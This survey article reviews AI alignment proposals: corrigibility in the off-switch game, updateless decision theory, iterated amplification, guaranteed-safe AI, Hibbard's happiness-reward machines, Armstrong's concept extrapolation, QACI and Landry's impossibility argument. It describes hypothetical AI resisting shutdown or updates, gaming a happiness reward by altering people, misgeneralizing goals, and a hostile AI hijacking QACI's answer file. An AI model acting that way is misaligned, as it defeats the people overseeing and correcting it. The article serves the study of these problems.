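Nayebi describes his 2025 proposal as the "first complete formal solution" to corrigibility in the off-switch game, a simple model in which an agent decides whether to let a person turn it off. The claim is limited to that game, and the solution still depends on learning the proposal's five rewards accurately from data.

*Corrigibility Transformation*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, describes how to convert an ordinary goal into one that accepts updates. The agent predicts the reward it would receive if it could prevent an update without giving anything up, then pursues that prediction one step at a time. It therefore gains nothing by actually preventing the update, which resembles the compensation in Armstrong's method. The paper reports corrigible behaviour in grid worlds and in language models given the new goal in a prompt.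 It also says there was previously no reliable way to specify a goal that allows updates without hurting performance. If that is right, none of the earlier proposals since 2010 had solved the problem.

| Claimant and position | Claim | Main objection | Uptake | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong, researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, 2010 | A corrected score makes an AI indifferent to an event | The 2015 version gives no reason to build obedient successors and a reason to manage the news | Built on by MIRI's researchers, Holtman and others | A useful method, not a full solution |
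| Holtman, self-funded, 2019 | A safety layer meets all five conditions and a sixth | It relies on assumptions about successors and the cost of tampering | Forum replies, citations and his own follow-up papers | Not accepted as a full solution |
| Thornley, at Oxford by 2024 | Training agents to have preferential gaps could solve the problem | The gaps may not last, and they may cost some performance | Contest prize, small experiments and discussion in later papers | Still open |
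| Snyder, contest entrant, 2023 | Two attractive requirements conflict | A good design may not need both | Contest prize | A partial result, useful for checking designs |

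## Which other individual proposals were taken up by the field?

Thornley's preferential gaps proposal won a prize and led to some small experiments. Three proposals outside the shutdown literature led to more work. Philosophers now debate in journals a theory developed from Wei Dai's decision rule, OpenAI ran experiments on Paul Christiano's training scheme, and a British government agency funded a programme based on David Dalrymple's architecture. The field did not accept any of these as a full solution, nor had the three researchers claimed to have one.

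### Dai's updateless decision theory

Dai is a cryptographer best known for b-money, a 1998 design for digital cash. He held no academic post in philosophy or AI, and *Timeline of Wei Dai publications* consists mostly of posts to mailing lists and LessWrong. In August 2009 he posted *Towards a New Decision Theory* on LessWrong. He had sent an early version of the idea to a mailing list in 2006, according to *Timeline of decision theory*.

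Decision theory tries to define the best choice available to an agent. Causal decision theory recommends the action that would cause the best results, and evidential decision theory recommends the action you would be most pleased to learn you had taken. They give different answers to Newcomb's problem, in which you can take either a closed box alone or both that box and a second one that always holds $1,000. A reliable predictor has put $1 million in the closed box if it expected you to take only that box, and has left it empty otherwise. Causal decision theory recommends taking both boxes because your choice can't change what is inside, but people who do this usually leave with $1,000.

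Dai asked readers to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm, which receives an input and must return an output. The algorithm considers the programs that might describe the world and finds every place where those programs run it or something that always gives the same output, such as a predictor's simulation of it. It then returns the output that makes those programs turn out best overall. Unusually, it doesn't first discard the worlds that its observations have ruled out, so people came to call the theory "updateless".

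Dai's first example was counterfactual mugging, a puzzle Vladimir Nesov had introduced five months earlier. A predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the AI for $100. If it lands tails, the predictor gives the AI $10,000 only if it predicts the AI would have paid after heads. In Dai's version, the AI starts with $100 and the coin has landed heads.

An AI that considers only its present situation will refuse, because paying would lose $100 and gain nothing. Dai's algorithm compares paying with refusing across both results of the toss. If the predictor is always right, refusing leaves the AI with $100 either way, while paying leaves it with nothing after heads and $10,100 after tails, an average of $5,050, so the AI pays. Paying has the higher average as long as the predictor is right more than 50.5 per cent of the time.

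In ordinary cases, the algorithm gives the same answers as an agent that updates on what it has seen. Dai described an AI that predicts the colour of each ball drawn from an urn with five red and five white balls. If the first ball is red, the best prediction for the second is a 4 in 9 chance of red.

The 2009 version chose one output for one input at a time, and Dai soon found a case where this failed. Suppose someone copies you, numbers the copies 1 and 2, and asks each to choose A or B without talking to the other. Each copy gets $10 only if the choices differ. Both copies reason the same way, so they choose the same letter and get nothing.

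In February 2010, Dai changed the rule so that the agent first chooses a policy that assigns an action to every possible input, and then takes the action assigned to the input it received. Both copies can now choose the policy "1 chooses A, 2 chooses B" and collect the money. This works because the copies have the same code and the same preferences. Dai thought this kind of reasoning alone might not be able to produce a fair result among agents with different preferences.

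#### First reactions

Dai's claim was modest. He hoped his alternative would be "not so paradox-prone", and he named two major open problems it depended on: how to reason about mathematical facts that an agent hasn't worked out yet, and how to translate a person's preferences into preferences about programs.

Readers took the post seriously at once. One reader, however, complained that people kept comparing it with timeless decision theory, which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, had not yet published. Yudkowsky posted a summary, *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, within a week.

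The comments soon turned to a problem that is still open, in which two people each write an AI and the AIs play one round of the prisoner's dilemma without seeing each other's code. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. A supporter of timeless decision theory expected the AIs to cooperate because their decisions were related. Dai replied that if everyone wrote cooperative AIs, a programmer with a brain lesion that made him defect would take everyone else's money.

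#### Use in later papers

MIRI's researchers adopted the theory and wrote it up for an academic audience. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) argued that decision theory matters for AI because people may copy an AI system or read its code to predict what it will do. They credited Dai with combining two ideas: choosing policies instead of single actions, and treating a choice as the output of an algorithm that may run in several places. They also named philosophers who had independently reached parts of the theory, including David Gauthier and Wolfgang Spohn.

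The second idea explains why an agent might cooperate with an exact copy of itself. In Soares and Fallenstein's version of the prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get 2 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 3 while the other player gets 0. A causal decision theorist treats the copy's choice as fixed and defects. The copy does the same, so both get 1. An agent that realizes both choices come from the same algorithm will cooperate and get 2. If the other player makes the same choice only 90 per cent of the time, cooperating still earns more on average (1.8, against 1.2 for defecting).

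Evidential decision theory also gets this case right, but it has a costly weakness. Suppose there is a 0.4 per cent chance of a scandal that would cost an AI investor $150 million. An honest researcher, who knows whether there is a scandal and can predict the AI's behaviour, sends it a message asking for $100 million in only two situations:

- There is no scandal, and the AI will pay.
- There is a scandal, and the AI will refuse.

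An evidential agent pays when the message arrives, because paying would be evidence that there is no scandal. But paying can't prevent a scandal, and an agent known to pay will receive the message 99.6 per cent of the time. Such an agent loses $100.2 million on average, while an agent that always refuses loses $0.6 million.

| Problem | Causal | Evidential | Updateless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Takes both boxes | Takes one box | Takes one box |
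| Prisoner's dilemma with a copy | Defects | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| Message about a scandal | Refuses to pay | Pays | Refuses to pay |
| Counterfactual mugging | Refuses to pay | Refuses to pay | Pays |

Soares and Fallenstein concluded that nobody had fully formalized Dai's second idea. To compare its options, an agent must work out what would happen if its algorithm returned an answer that it doesn't return. This is a bit like asking what would follow if 7 were even, and there is no accepted method for answering such questions.

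Two years later, MIRI presented a closely related theory called functional decision theory. Soares and Levinstein (2017), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, called it a generalization of Dai's theory and a successor to Yudkowsky's. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, claimed that agents who follow it earn more than those who follow causal decision theory in Newcomb's problem, and more than those who follow either causal or evidential decision theory in some other cases. *The Journal of Philosophy*, one of the discipline's leading journals, published the Damascus paper as Levinstein and Soares (2020), about 11 years after the original idea appeared in a forum post.

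Other researchers have used the updateless part on its own. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) describes functional decision theory as updatelessness combined with an unusual notion of causation. Its diagrams let researchers study either part without accepting the other.

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) tests software agents built on infra-Bayesianism, a theory of how to act when an agent can't settle on a single probability for each outcome. In a version of Newcomb's problem, the agent chose how often to take one box, and a predictor read this policy with varying accuracy. At 90 per cent accuracy, for example, the predictor would expect one-boxing 90 per cent of the time from an agent that always took one box, and 10 per cent of the time from an agent that never did. The agent consistently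 found the best policy at each level of accuracy. But it already had a model of this kind of problem and full information about the rewards, so the experiment doesn't show that an agent could discover by itself that something was predicting it.

#### What critics said

Many philosophers reject the standard by which these theories come out ahead. In *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), Wolfgang Schwarz considers a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. An agent who sees $1 million in one box and $1,000 in the other can take both. People who would leave the $1,000 usually end up richer, but Schwarz holds that this is because the predictor rewards an irrational choice. The dispute is hard to settle with examples because both sides agree about which agents end up richer.

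William MacAskill described a more alarming case in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. You must take one of two boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will kill you, and the right box is harmless but costs $100. A predictor that almost never errs put the bomb there because it predicted you would choose the right box. Functional decision theory recommends taking the left box, because an agent with that policy nearly always finds no bomb and saves $100. MacAskill thought this advice was plainly wrong for someone who can see the bomb.

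Some philosophers still defend causal decision theory. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) calls functional decision theory an interesting alternative but recommends taking both boxes in the standard Newcomb's problem. It constructs a series of cases leading from an uncontroversial one to Newcomb's problem, and challenges critics to identify the step where causal reasoning stops being correct. However, a participant in the debate over *Functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong* says that a significant share of the most accomplished philosophers working in industry accept some version of functional decision theory, though nobody seems to have counted them.

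#### Dai's own later judgement

In 2023, Dai wrote in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* that he was "really not sure at this point whether UDT is even on the right track". He thought MIRI might have interested more philosophers by presenting the work as a set of new puzzles instead of as a clear advance. He conceded that this criticism was probably unfair, because he didn't think he had objected when MIRI sent him drafts. UDT had looked like an advance early on because it seemed to solve several problems at once, and nobody knew how long the remaining ones would stay open.

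Dai listed seven unsolved problems. One is that people seem to care more about themselves than about other copies or possible versions of themselves. In counterfactual mugging, the person who pays $100 is not the one who receives $10,000, and the theory assumes that this makes no difference. Dai regards it as a puzzle whether a person should pay, though he is more confident that we should build AIs that do. He also pointed out that the theory assumes an agent can read its own source code, which people can't do.

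Another of the seven resembles the 2009 argument about the man with the lesion. Suppose nine updateless agents and one causal agent are paired at random for the prisoner's dilemma, and nobody knows which is which. With the payoffs above, the updateless agents do better by cooperating, since they usually meet each other, and they average about 1.8 points. The causal agent always meets a cooperator, defects, and gets 3. It therefore has no reason to adopt the updateless theory, which makes it harder to call the theory an improvement.

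In the comments, a researcher working on infra-Bayesianism argued that progress since 2009 supported the intuition behind the theory, even if the old formal versions were wrong. Dai was not persuaded. In his experience, philosophical approaches that look close to a final answer tend to run into new problems. He admitted that his scepticism had once served him badly, when he paid little attention to a message from Bitcoin's inventor. Dai has mostly stopped working on decision theory, but others still use his idea. *The entangled dimensions of decision theory* describes his reference to the 2009 post as especially helpful.

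### Christiano's amplification

Christiano proposed approval-directed agents on his blog in 2014, while he was a doctoral student in theoretical computer science at the University of California, Berkeley. Such an agent takes whichever action it expects its overseer would rate most highly after thinking about it at length, and has no goal of its own. If the overseer would disapprove of disabling an off-switch, the agent has no reason to do it. The proposal also allows for mistakes, because an overseer who notices a problem can rate actions differently in future.

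The difficulty is that a person can't sensibly rate the actions of a system that understands much more than they do. Christiano's answer, which he developed over the next few years, was to let the overseer use AI assistants. He called the method iterated amplification, and one round goes like this:

1. A person receives a question that is too hard to answer directly and breaks it into easier ones.
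2. Copies of the current model answer the easier questions.
3. The person combines their answers into an answer to the original question.
4. Training teaches the model to give that combined answer in a single step.

The improved model then serves as the assistant in the next round. Suppose a rule moves 64 numbered counters to new positions, and someone wants to know where counter 5 will be after 1,024 moves. At first, the model can work out only one move. The person doesn't know the answer either, but knows that two moves are one move followed by another. After one round the model can work out two moves in a single step, after two rounds four, and after ten rounds 1,024.

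Christiano hoped that each round would preserve alignment as well as add ability. If the person and the assistants are trustworthy, their combined answers should be too, and so should a model that learns to imitate them. He presented this as a research direction, and it depends on two large assumptions: that hard questions can be divided into easier ones, and that training copies the answers faithfully.

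#### The experiments at OpenAI

Christiano joined OpenAI in 2017. That year he and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published an experiment on the simplest part of the proposal, learning from human judgement. A person watched pairs of short video clips of a model's behaviour and picked the better one. A second model learned to predict these choices and used its predictions to reward the first model. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took the person less than an hour. OpenAI and other companies later used the same basic technique, reinforcement learning from human feedback, to train chatbots. It is probably the most widely used result of Christiano's work, but it does not include amplification, since the person judges without AI help.

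Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei tested amplification itself in 2018 on five small algorithmic tasks, one of them much like the counter example, with a short program standing in for the person. The model never saw a correct answer to a hard question, but it learned all five tasks, only modestly more slowly than a model trained directly on the correct answers. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to break up a question, while direct training needed tens of millions of correct answers. This was good evidence that the procedure can work when a perfect way of dividing the problem is already known, but for most questions that people care about, no such way is known.

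In 2021, OpenAI ran a more realistic test by training a version of GPT-3 to summarize whole books. The model summarized short passages, then summarized the summaries, and so on until one was left, so people could judge each step without reading the book. People who had read the books scored roughly 5 per cent of the best model's summaries at 6 out of 7, about the average for a human summary, and about 15 per cent at 5 out of 7. The summaries often covered the important events but failed to connect them, as one would expect if the meaning of a book isn't contained in its separate passages.

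#### The main objections

Yudkowsky argued against the scheme in detail in 2018. He doubted that many short pieces of ordinary thinking could together match the work of someone who spends years on a subject, and that the model would copy the person faithfully enough at each step. He also argued that combining many slightly misaligned parts need not produce an aligned whole.

Errors could build up over many steps. If an answer depends on 1,024 small steps, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of error, and one error spoils the result, the chance of a correct answer is 0.99^1,024, or about 1 in 30,000. Checking and repeating steps can greatly reduce random mistakes, but they help much less if every copy of the model makes the same mistake, as copies of one model tend to do.

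Dai raised a different objection the same year. One way to protect the person from manipulation by a clever argument or a strange input is to show them only very small pieces of each problem. But someone who sees only small pieces can't use much of their judgement or values and is in effect following a rulebook, which weakens the main reason for having a person in the scheme.

Christiano also came to see limits in amplification. In 2021, the year he left OpenAI, he and his colleagues at ARC considered in their ELK report whether AI assistants could help people understand what a model knows. They described a counterexample in which a model learns something in training that people could not work out even with this help, so amplification does not solve ELK by ARC's worst-case standard.

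#### What survives

Few people now train models by the exact four-step procedure, but its central idea is still used in scalable oversight, a group of methods in which AI helps people supervise systems they couldn't supervise alone. In a 2022 OpenAI experiment, people who read a model's criticisms of a summary found about 50 per cent more flaws than people who didn't. Researchers also use weaker models they trust to monitor stronger ones, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*.

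Transformer quotes two researchers who give these methods qualified approval. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, says the basic versions have worked better than he expected, though people have put less effort into them than he hoped. He expects a lot to break down once models are far more capable than people. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic and worked on both the 2017 and 2021 experiments, says researchers are still working "on easy mode" because current models aren't really superhuman. Amplification was designed for superhuman models, so the most important claim about it is still untested.

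### Dalrymple's open agency architecture

David Dalrymple, who received the $5,000 from ARC, published his open agency architecture in December 2022 on the Alignment Forum, LessWrong's sister site for alignment research. He had worked in software and cryptocurrency research, and at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The term "open agency" comes from Eric Drexler, who used it for AI systems made of separate parts with plans that people can inspect, rather than one agent with hidden plans.

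The architecture has three main parts. A world model describes mathematically how the relevant part of the world behaves and how uncertain that description is. A specification states which outcomes are unacceptable. A verifier then checks a proof that, according to the world model, a proposed AI controller will keep the chance of those outcomes below a set limit.

One example is an AI that balances supply and demand on an electricity grid. The world model would cover power stations, lines, weather and demand, and the specification might allow at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of a major blackout each year. A powerful AI system could design the controller and write the proof. Nobody would have to trust that system, because checking a proof is much easier than finding one, and a small, well-understood program can do the checking. If the proof failed, the controller would not be used.

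Dalrymple's full plan was far more ambitious than running a grid. He wanted a world model good enough to guide AI through the most dangerous period of its development, and he listed the hypotheses that would have to be true for this to work. For example, people would have to be able to understand the model and write down conditions that would rule out a catastrophe, and checking the proofs would have to be feasible. The original post was short and technical, and in 2023 two other researchers published a long explanation for people who had found it hard to follow.

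#### From a post to a programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds risky long-term research, made Dalrymple a programme director in 2023. His programme, Safeguarded AI, had a budget of £59 million, more than a thousand times what AI Alignment Awards paid in main prizes. The programme narrowed the plan to something closer to the grid example, and funded mathematical tools, machine learning that produces verifiable controllers, and trials in areas such as energy and health care. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited researchers in AI, joined as its scientific director in 2024.

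That year, Dalrymple, Bengio, Stuart Russell and others published a paper that grouped this and similar work under the name "guaranteed safe AI". They defined the approach by the same three parts and allowed for guarantees of different strengths. They proposed a research agenda and did not claim to have built a general-purpose AI system with such a guarantee.

The main objection is that a proof applies only to the world model. If the grid model leaves out a way for a heatwave to damage several lines at once, the proof can be valid and the grid can still fail. Andrew Dickson argued in 2024 that this would be a severe limit for the threats people worry about most, because nobody can model a human body or a society in anything like the detail a strong guarantee would need. Supporters can reply that engineers already rely on imperfect models of bridges and aircraft, and that a model with stated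 uncertainty is better than none. This reply seems right for a grid, where people know most of the components, but less convincing for an AI system that can talk to anyone about anything.

#### The revised estimate

In January 2026, Dalrymple lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50 per cent to 5–8 per cent, Transformer reports. That is still high, and Transformer points out that it could exceed some estimates of the combined risk from nuclear war, climate change and engineered pandemics.

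His reasons come more from the behaviour of current models than from proofs. Transformer describes him as optimistic about scalable oversight, particularly because he finds today's models more aligned than he expected. That is closer to Christiano's approach than to his own. The new estimate also assumes no further progress on alignment, so it excludes anything that Safeguarded AI might achieve later.

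## Which proposals drew little response or were rejected?

Dai, Christiano and Dalrymple faced serious criticism, but other people still put years of work into their ideas. Bill Hibbard, Stuart Armstrong, Tamsin Leake and Forrest Landry also made ambitious claims about alignment, but these attracted much less follow-up work. Hibbard eventually admitted in print that his original idea contained an error. The other three cases are harder to classify.

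### Silence and refutation

A refutation identifies a false premise, a step that doesn't follow, or a case in which the proposal fails. Silence is harder to interpret, because readers may have thought the proposal too obviously wrong to answer, found it too long, or never seen it. Some people dismiss a proposal after a brief look. An experienced reader's first impression is some evidence of a proposal's quality, but it doesn't give the author a specific objection to answer.

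Suppose, using invented numbers, that 5 of every 100 proposals contain a sound and useful idea, and that readers ignore 60 per cent of the bad proposals and 30 per cent of the good ones. Readers then ignore 57 bad proposals and, on average, 1.5 good ones, so an ignored proposal has about a 2.6 per cent chance of being sound, roughly half the 5 per cent chance it had before anyone knew how readers would respond. If readers ignored good and bad proposals equally often, being ignored would not change the chance. A valid counterexample to a claimed full solution reduces it to zero.

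### Hibbard's machines that value happiness

In 2001 Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, published a column called *Super-intelligent Machines*. He suggested building fairly simple machines that learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then build this ability into far more intelligent machines, which would be rewarded when people were happy and punished when they were unhappy.

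Yudkowsky attacked the idea on a mailing list two years later. He argued that either a happiness drug or vast numbers of tiny mechanical mannequins would satisfy the rule, and that the AI would seem to work properly until it was powerful enough to replace people. In *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, Hibbard (2003) replied that the essence of intelligence is a simulation of the world that predicts long-term effects.

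The dispute resumed when Yudkowsky criticised the 2001 column in a draft book chapter, asking whether Hibbard's AI would fill the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces. Yudkowsky wrote in *Re: Two draft papers* (2006) that other AI researchers had made similar mistakes, but Hibbard had put his in print. In *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), Hibbard accused Yudkowsky of contradicting himself by imagining an AI clever enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley face from a person.

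Yudkowsky answered in *Magical Categories* (2008) that examples alone can't determine which concept a machine learns. There are 16 possible black-and-white pictures of four pixels. If a trainer labels ten of them as smiles or non-smiles, there are still 2⁶ = 64 ways to label the other six, all consistent with the training. Yudkowsky's own example used pictures of 256 by 256 pixels, of which there are 2^65,536. Which labelling the machine adopts depends on the patterns its learning method favours, which may not be the ones its designers had in mind.

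This deals with the charge of contradiction, because an AI can know that a smiley face isn't a person and still receive a reward for it. But it doesn't show that a well-trained recogniser would make this mistake. Hibbard had assumed a recogniser more accurate than people, and a sensible learning method might easily reject tiny smiley faces.

Yudkowsky's stronger objection was that even an AI that perfectly recognised genuine human smiles, and was rewarded for them, could fix people's faces into permanent smiles. In 2004 Hibbard had revised the proposal so that people's expressions of agreement would help train the machine's definition of happiness. Yudkowsky replied that the AI could then mass-produce things that resembled programmers agreeing.

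Hibbard (2012), in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, finally conceded that the AI would gain by changing people to make them easier to satisfy. This is close to Yudkowsky's point about the drug, though Hibbard credited the researchers Marcus Hutter and Daniel Dewey with describing the general problem. He still considered the smiley-face argument mistaken but said it no longer mattered.

#### Model-based utility functions

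Hibbard replaced the proposal with a different design. An agent that scores its own camera images can get a high score by putting a pleasant picture in front of the camera. In Hibbard's design, the agent uses its observations to infer the state of the world, then scores that state. Putting up the picture does not raise the score, because the agent's model of the world includes a picture in front of a camera.

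Hibbard proposed judging possible futures by the values people hold before the agent acts, so that the agent would gain nothing by changing people to make them easier to please. The designer still has to say which parts of the agent's learned model represent people and their values, a problem closely related to the one ARC later described in ELK. Using present values also makes it harder to allow for people changing their minds for good reasons.

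The Singularity Institute (now MIRI) gave Hibbard's 2012 paper *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors* a prize for the best safety paper at that year's conference on artificial general intelligence. Hibbard remained more optimistic than the institute. In the *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI*, he argued that people learn each other's values through long acquaintance, and that much more intelligent machines should therefore be able to learn human values too.

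Hibbard received at least five substantive responses, four from Yudkowsky and one from Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the institute. His 2001 proposal was clearly refuted, and he disowned it in 2012. One part of it resembles reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Christiano and others developed separately. They did not claim that a learned measure of human approval would keep a superintelligent machine safe.

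### Armstrong's concept extrapolation

Armstrong, who had proposed utility indifference in 2010, later worked on concept extrapolation, his term for how an AI should apply what it has learned to unfamiliar situations. By September 2022 he had left Oxford to work on it at a company called Aligned AI. That month Filan (2022) interviewed him in *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* about when such extrapolation is possible and whether a concept has only one correct extension.

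A year later, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) announced a result on goal misgeneralization in *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation*. They call the problem "solveable" in the introduction, but in the conclusion they more cautiously describe success in one environment as a good start and say that the method "could scale to a full solution".

#### The CoinRun test

CoinRun is a simple video game in which a character starts on the left, avoids monsters and lava, and tries to collect a coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Langosco, Koch and colleagues, demonstrates the problem with a version in which the coin is always at the right-hand end during training, so collecting the coin and reaching the end earn the same reward. The test levels put the coin in random places to reveal which of the two goals the agent has learned.

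Armstrong and colleagues first trained an ordinary agent for 200 million steps. In the test it often ran past the coin and kept jumping against the wall on the right. They then used their own method, the Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation (ACE), in four stages:

1. The agent trains on the original levels and records which situations earn a reward.
2. It explores 50 new levels without receiving any reward and saves images from the first 50 steps of each.
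3. ACE compares the old and new images and produces two guesses about the true goal, which turn out to correspond to reaching the right-hand end and getting the coin.
4. A person looks at an image representing each guess and picks the correct one. The agent then trains for another 100,000 steps, rewarding itself according to that guess.

In a "prudent" version without the human choice, the agent pursues the average of the two guesses and so tries to do both. Armstrong and colleagues tested the agents on 50,000 levels and compared them with a baseline that always moved right.

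| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Always moves right | 55.50% |
| Ordinary training | 59.13% |
| ACE, prudent version | 65.42% |
| ACE with a human choice | 71.70% |

Armstrong and colleagues describe the best result as a more than fourfold improvement. They get that figure by dividing ACE's margin over the baseline, 16.20 points, by the ordinary agent's margin, 3.63 points. ACE collected about 21 per cent more coins than the ordinary agent but still missed the coin in 28 per cent of levels. It closed about 31 per cent of the gap between the ordinary agent and a perfect score, or 15 per cent without the human choice. Some of its failures may have been ordinary accidents with monsters or lava, which would not count as goal misgeneralization.

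The improvement is too large to be an accident of which levels came up, and 100,000 extra training steps are very few compared with 200 million. The agent also turned back for coins that the ordinary agent ignored. This is reasonable evidence that ACE found the right goal in this game. But the game has only two obvious candidate goals, and a person could recognise the right one from a picture. An AI that manages a company could have thousands of candidate goals, and the differences between them might not be visible in any picture.

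#### Reproduction and later use

The 2023 paper calls ACE proprietary and doesn't give enough detail for others to rebuild it. Outsiders could therefore repeat the test with the ordinary agent but not with ACE, the method behind the main claim. However, one of the test's designers confirmed that the team's way of scoring it was reasonable.

Armstrong also reported a test on pictures of faces, in *Alignment can improve generalisation through more robustly doing what a human wants*. All the smiling faces in the labelled data had a red bar under them, and all the frowning ones had a blue bar. The colour is much easier to learn than the expression, but ACE separated the two. The test reproduces, on a small scale, the problem that Yudkowsky had raised against Hibbard. When two patterns always occur together in the labelled data, a learner can't determine from that data which one is intended, but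 it can detect both and request clarification.

In 2025 Oliver Daniels, Armstrong and several others published a fuller account of the algorithm. The algorithm trains a set of classifiers that agree on the labelled examples but disagree about some new ones. They reported that it matched or beat existing methods on several image tests and was competitive at detecting tampered measurements, a practical problem related to ELK. Armstrong is an author of both papers, so these results are not an independent reproduction, but the published method lets other people attempt one.

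Armstrong's larger claim remains untested beyond small problems, rather than refuted. As of 2026, ACE is best regarded as a partial result, and nobody has shown that it would choose the right goal for a highly capable agent.

### Leake's question-answer counterfactual intervals

Leake wants to give an AI a goal, written entirely in mathematics, that would produce good results if an AI of unlimited ability pursued it. Nobody can write down human values directly in this form, so Leake's proposal, question-answer counterfactual intervals (QACI), uses a formula that refers to what a particular person would say after thinking about the matter for a long time.

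The construction works roughly like this:

1. A researcher saves a file containing a long, unique string of data. This is the "question".
2. After a fixed interval, say a week, the researcher saves a second file, the "answer". Its contents hardly matter, because its purpose is to mark where an answer would appear.
3. The formula considers many possible mathematical descriptions of the world and looks for the two files in each.
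4. It replaces the first file with a real question, works out how the week would then have gone, and reads the new contents of the second file.
5. The question asks for a way of scoring possible futures, and the AI's goal is to maximise the score that the answer defines.

A week is too short to describe everything people value, so the imagined researcher can answer with another question, which begins another imagined week. A chain of 520 weeks would provide ten years of work, and the researcher could also consult many imagined copies of themselves. The AI would only have to estimate the result rather than simulate all of this exactly, as someone can estimate the answer to a long calculation without completing it.

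#### Finding the files

Finding a file in a mathematical description of the world is difficult, because the description may be just a huge list of numbers. *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI* introduces a "carver", a function that splits the world into the file and everything else. The carver must also find the same place in a slightly different world and put a new file there. The sketch says that most carvers would return garbage, but expresses the hope that the few correct ones would give a strong enough signal.

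A simplified version that adopts the most common answer shows what this hope requires. If ten carvings out of 1,000 are correct and agree, it adopts their answer as long as the other 990 all return different wrong answers. But if 20 of the failures return the same string of zeros, it adopts the zeros. The formula therefore depends on wrong carvings not agreeing too often, which is hard to guarantee for every possible description of the world.

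Leake and Persson wrote out the mathematics in much more detail in *formalizing the QACI alignment formal goal* (2023). They were working at Orthogonal, an organisation set up to pursue this kind of research, and believed their version had most of the critical details filled in. They were claiming to have nearly finished specifying a goal, which is different from having an AI that would pursue it.

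#### The objections

One reader considered QACI a minor variation on Christiano's idea HCH, in which a person answers questions with the help of imagined copies of themselves, who have copies of their own. QACI therefore inherits some of HCH's problems, such as the possibility that strange but persuasive ideas might spread among the copies. Leake accepted that this could happen but thought it unlikely enough that the plan was still promising.

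The same reader described a more specific failure, in which someone else might build a hostile AI during one of the imagined weeks. If that AI realised it was inside a hypothetical world, it could take over the answer file and write its own goal there. Leake agreed that this was possible and suggested having perhaps a thousand copies check each other, but recognised that this would not help much if the hostile AI could corrupt the copies too. The failure counts as a counterexample by ARC's worst-case standard, though a shorter interval might reduce the risk.

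Another reader objected that an AI capable of using the formula would probably arrive only after a less careful developer had built something dangerous. Even with a perfect formula, the plan also needs an AI that pursues the formula its designers give it, and nobody knows how to train one. Current language models learn from examples and rewards, and they may not adopt the goal their designers meant to teach them.

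At least three readers responded to the substance of QACI, but its mathematics seems to have had no detailed outside review. The material's length and difficulty probably discouraged people. Leake and Persson's main post presents all the mathematics at once and sends newcomers to a separate introduction. In a LessWrong discussion about deceptive-looking solutions, one researcher argued that having no known fatal flaw is not enough. A proposal also needs a positive argument that it works and an argument that people could recover if it had missed something crucial. QACI had neither by the time of the 2023 formalisation.

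It is unclear what became of Orthogonal. As of 2026, no one has built an AI that uses QACI, and parts of the design have been criticised. Even if the full plan fails, it may be worth keeping the more modest idea that a designer can refer to the result of careful thought without knowing in advance what that result will be. Christiano's approval-directed agents already relied on a similar idea, so Leake can't take sole credit for it.

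### Landry's impossibility argument

Landry, a philosopher and systems theorist, claims that people can never keep a general AI safe indefinitely. Remmelt Ellen, who coordinates AI Safety Camp, a training programme for researchers, has spent years explaining the argument to the alignment community. He presented it most fully in the post *The Control Problem*, whose title goes on to ask whether the problem is unsolved or unsolvable. Will Petillo later set it out more compactly in *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, without endorsing it. In slightly shortened form, his version has eight steps leading to a conclusion:

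1. No system can fully observe, predict and control its surroundings.
2. Machinery that repairs, upgrades or copies itself will have effects that nobody foresaw.
3. Some of these effects will produce parts that tend to grow more than the AI intended.
4. Evolution favours the parts that grow over the parts that serve the original goals.
5. Holding back this evolution takes more control than any system can have.
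6. The parts that best serve their own needs gradually replace the others.
7. Machines and living things need incompatible physical conditions.
8. Self-sustaining machines have a competitive advantage over living things.

The conclusion is that the AI will eventually destroy all biological life, whatever goals it started with. The seventh step relies on examples such as chip manufacture, which uses temperatures and chemicals that would kill people. If the argument is right, solving the other alignment problems would only delay the disaster. *Substrate Needs Convergence*, a series of posts named after the theory, therefore says the only safe course is not to build such an AI.

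#### The fifth step

Suppose one in a million of an AI's components starts to copy itself 1 per cent faster than the rest in each generation. If nothing interferes, these components will be as numerous as the others after about 1,400 generations. If a control system removes 0.5 per cent of them per generation, this will take about 2,800 generations. If it removes 2 per cent, they will eventually disappear.

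The disaster is therefore inevitable only if control can't keep up with small errors and natural selection, and the fifth step is simply an assertion that it can't. Readers of *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* soon agreed that this was the crux. Petillo wrote that proving it was beyond the scope of his post, and compared the difficulty to predicting how three bodies orbit each other, where tiny errors grow until the forecast is useless. But many systems stay safe without a precise long-range forecast. A thermostat, for example, can keep correcting a room's temperature without predicting next month's weather.

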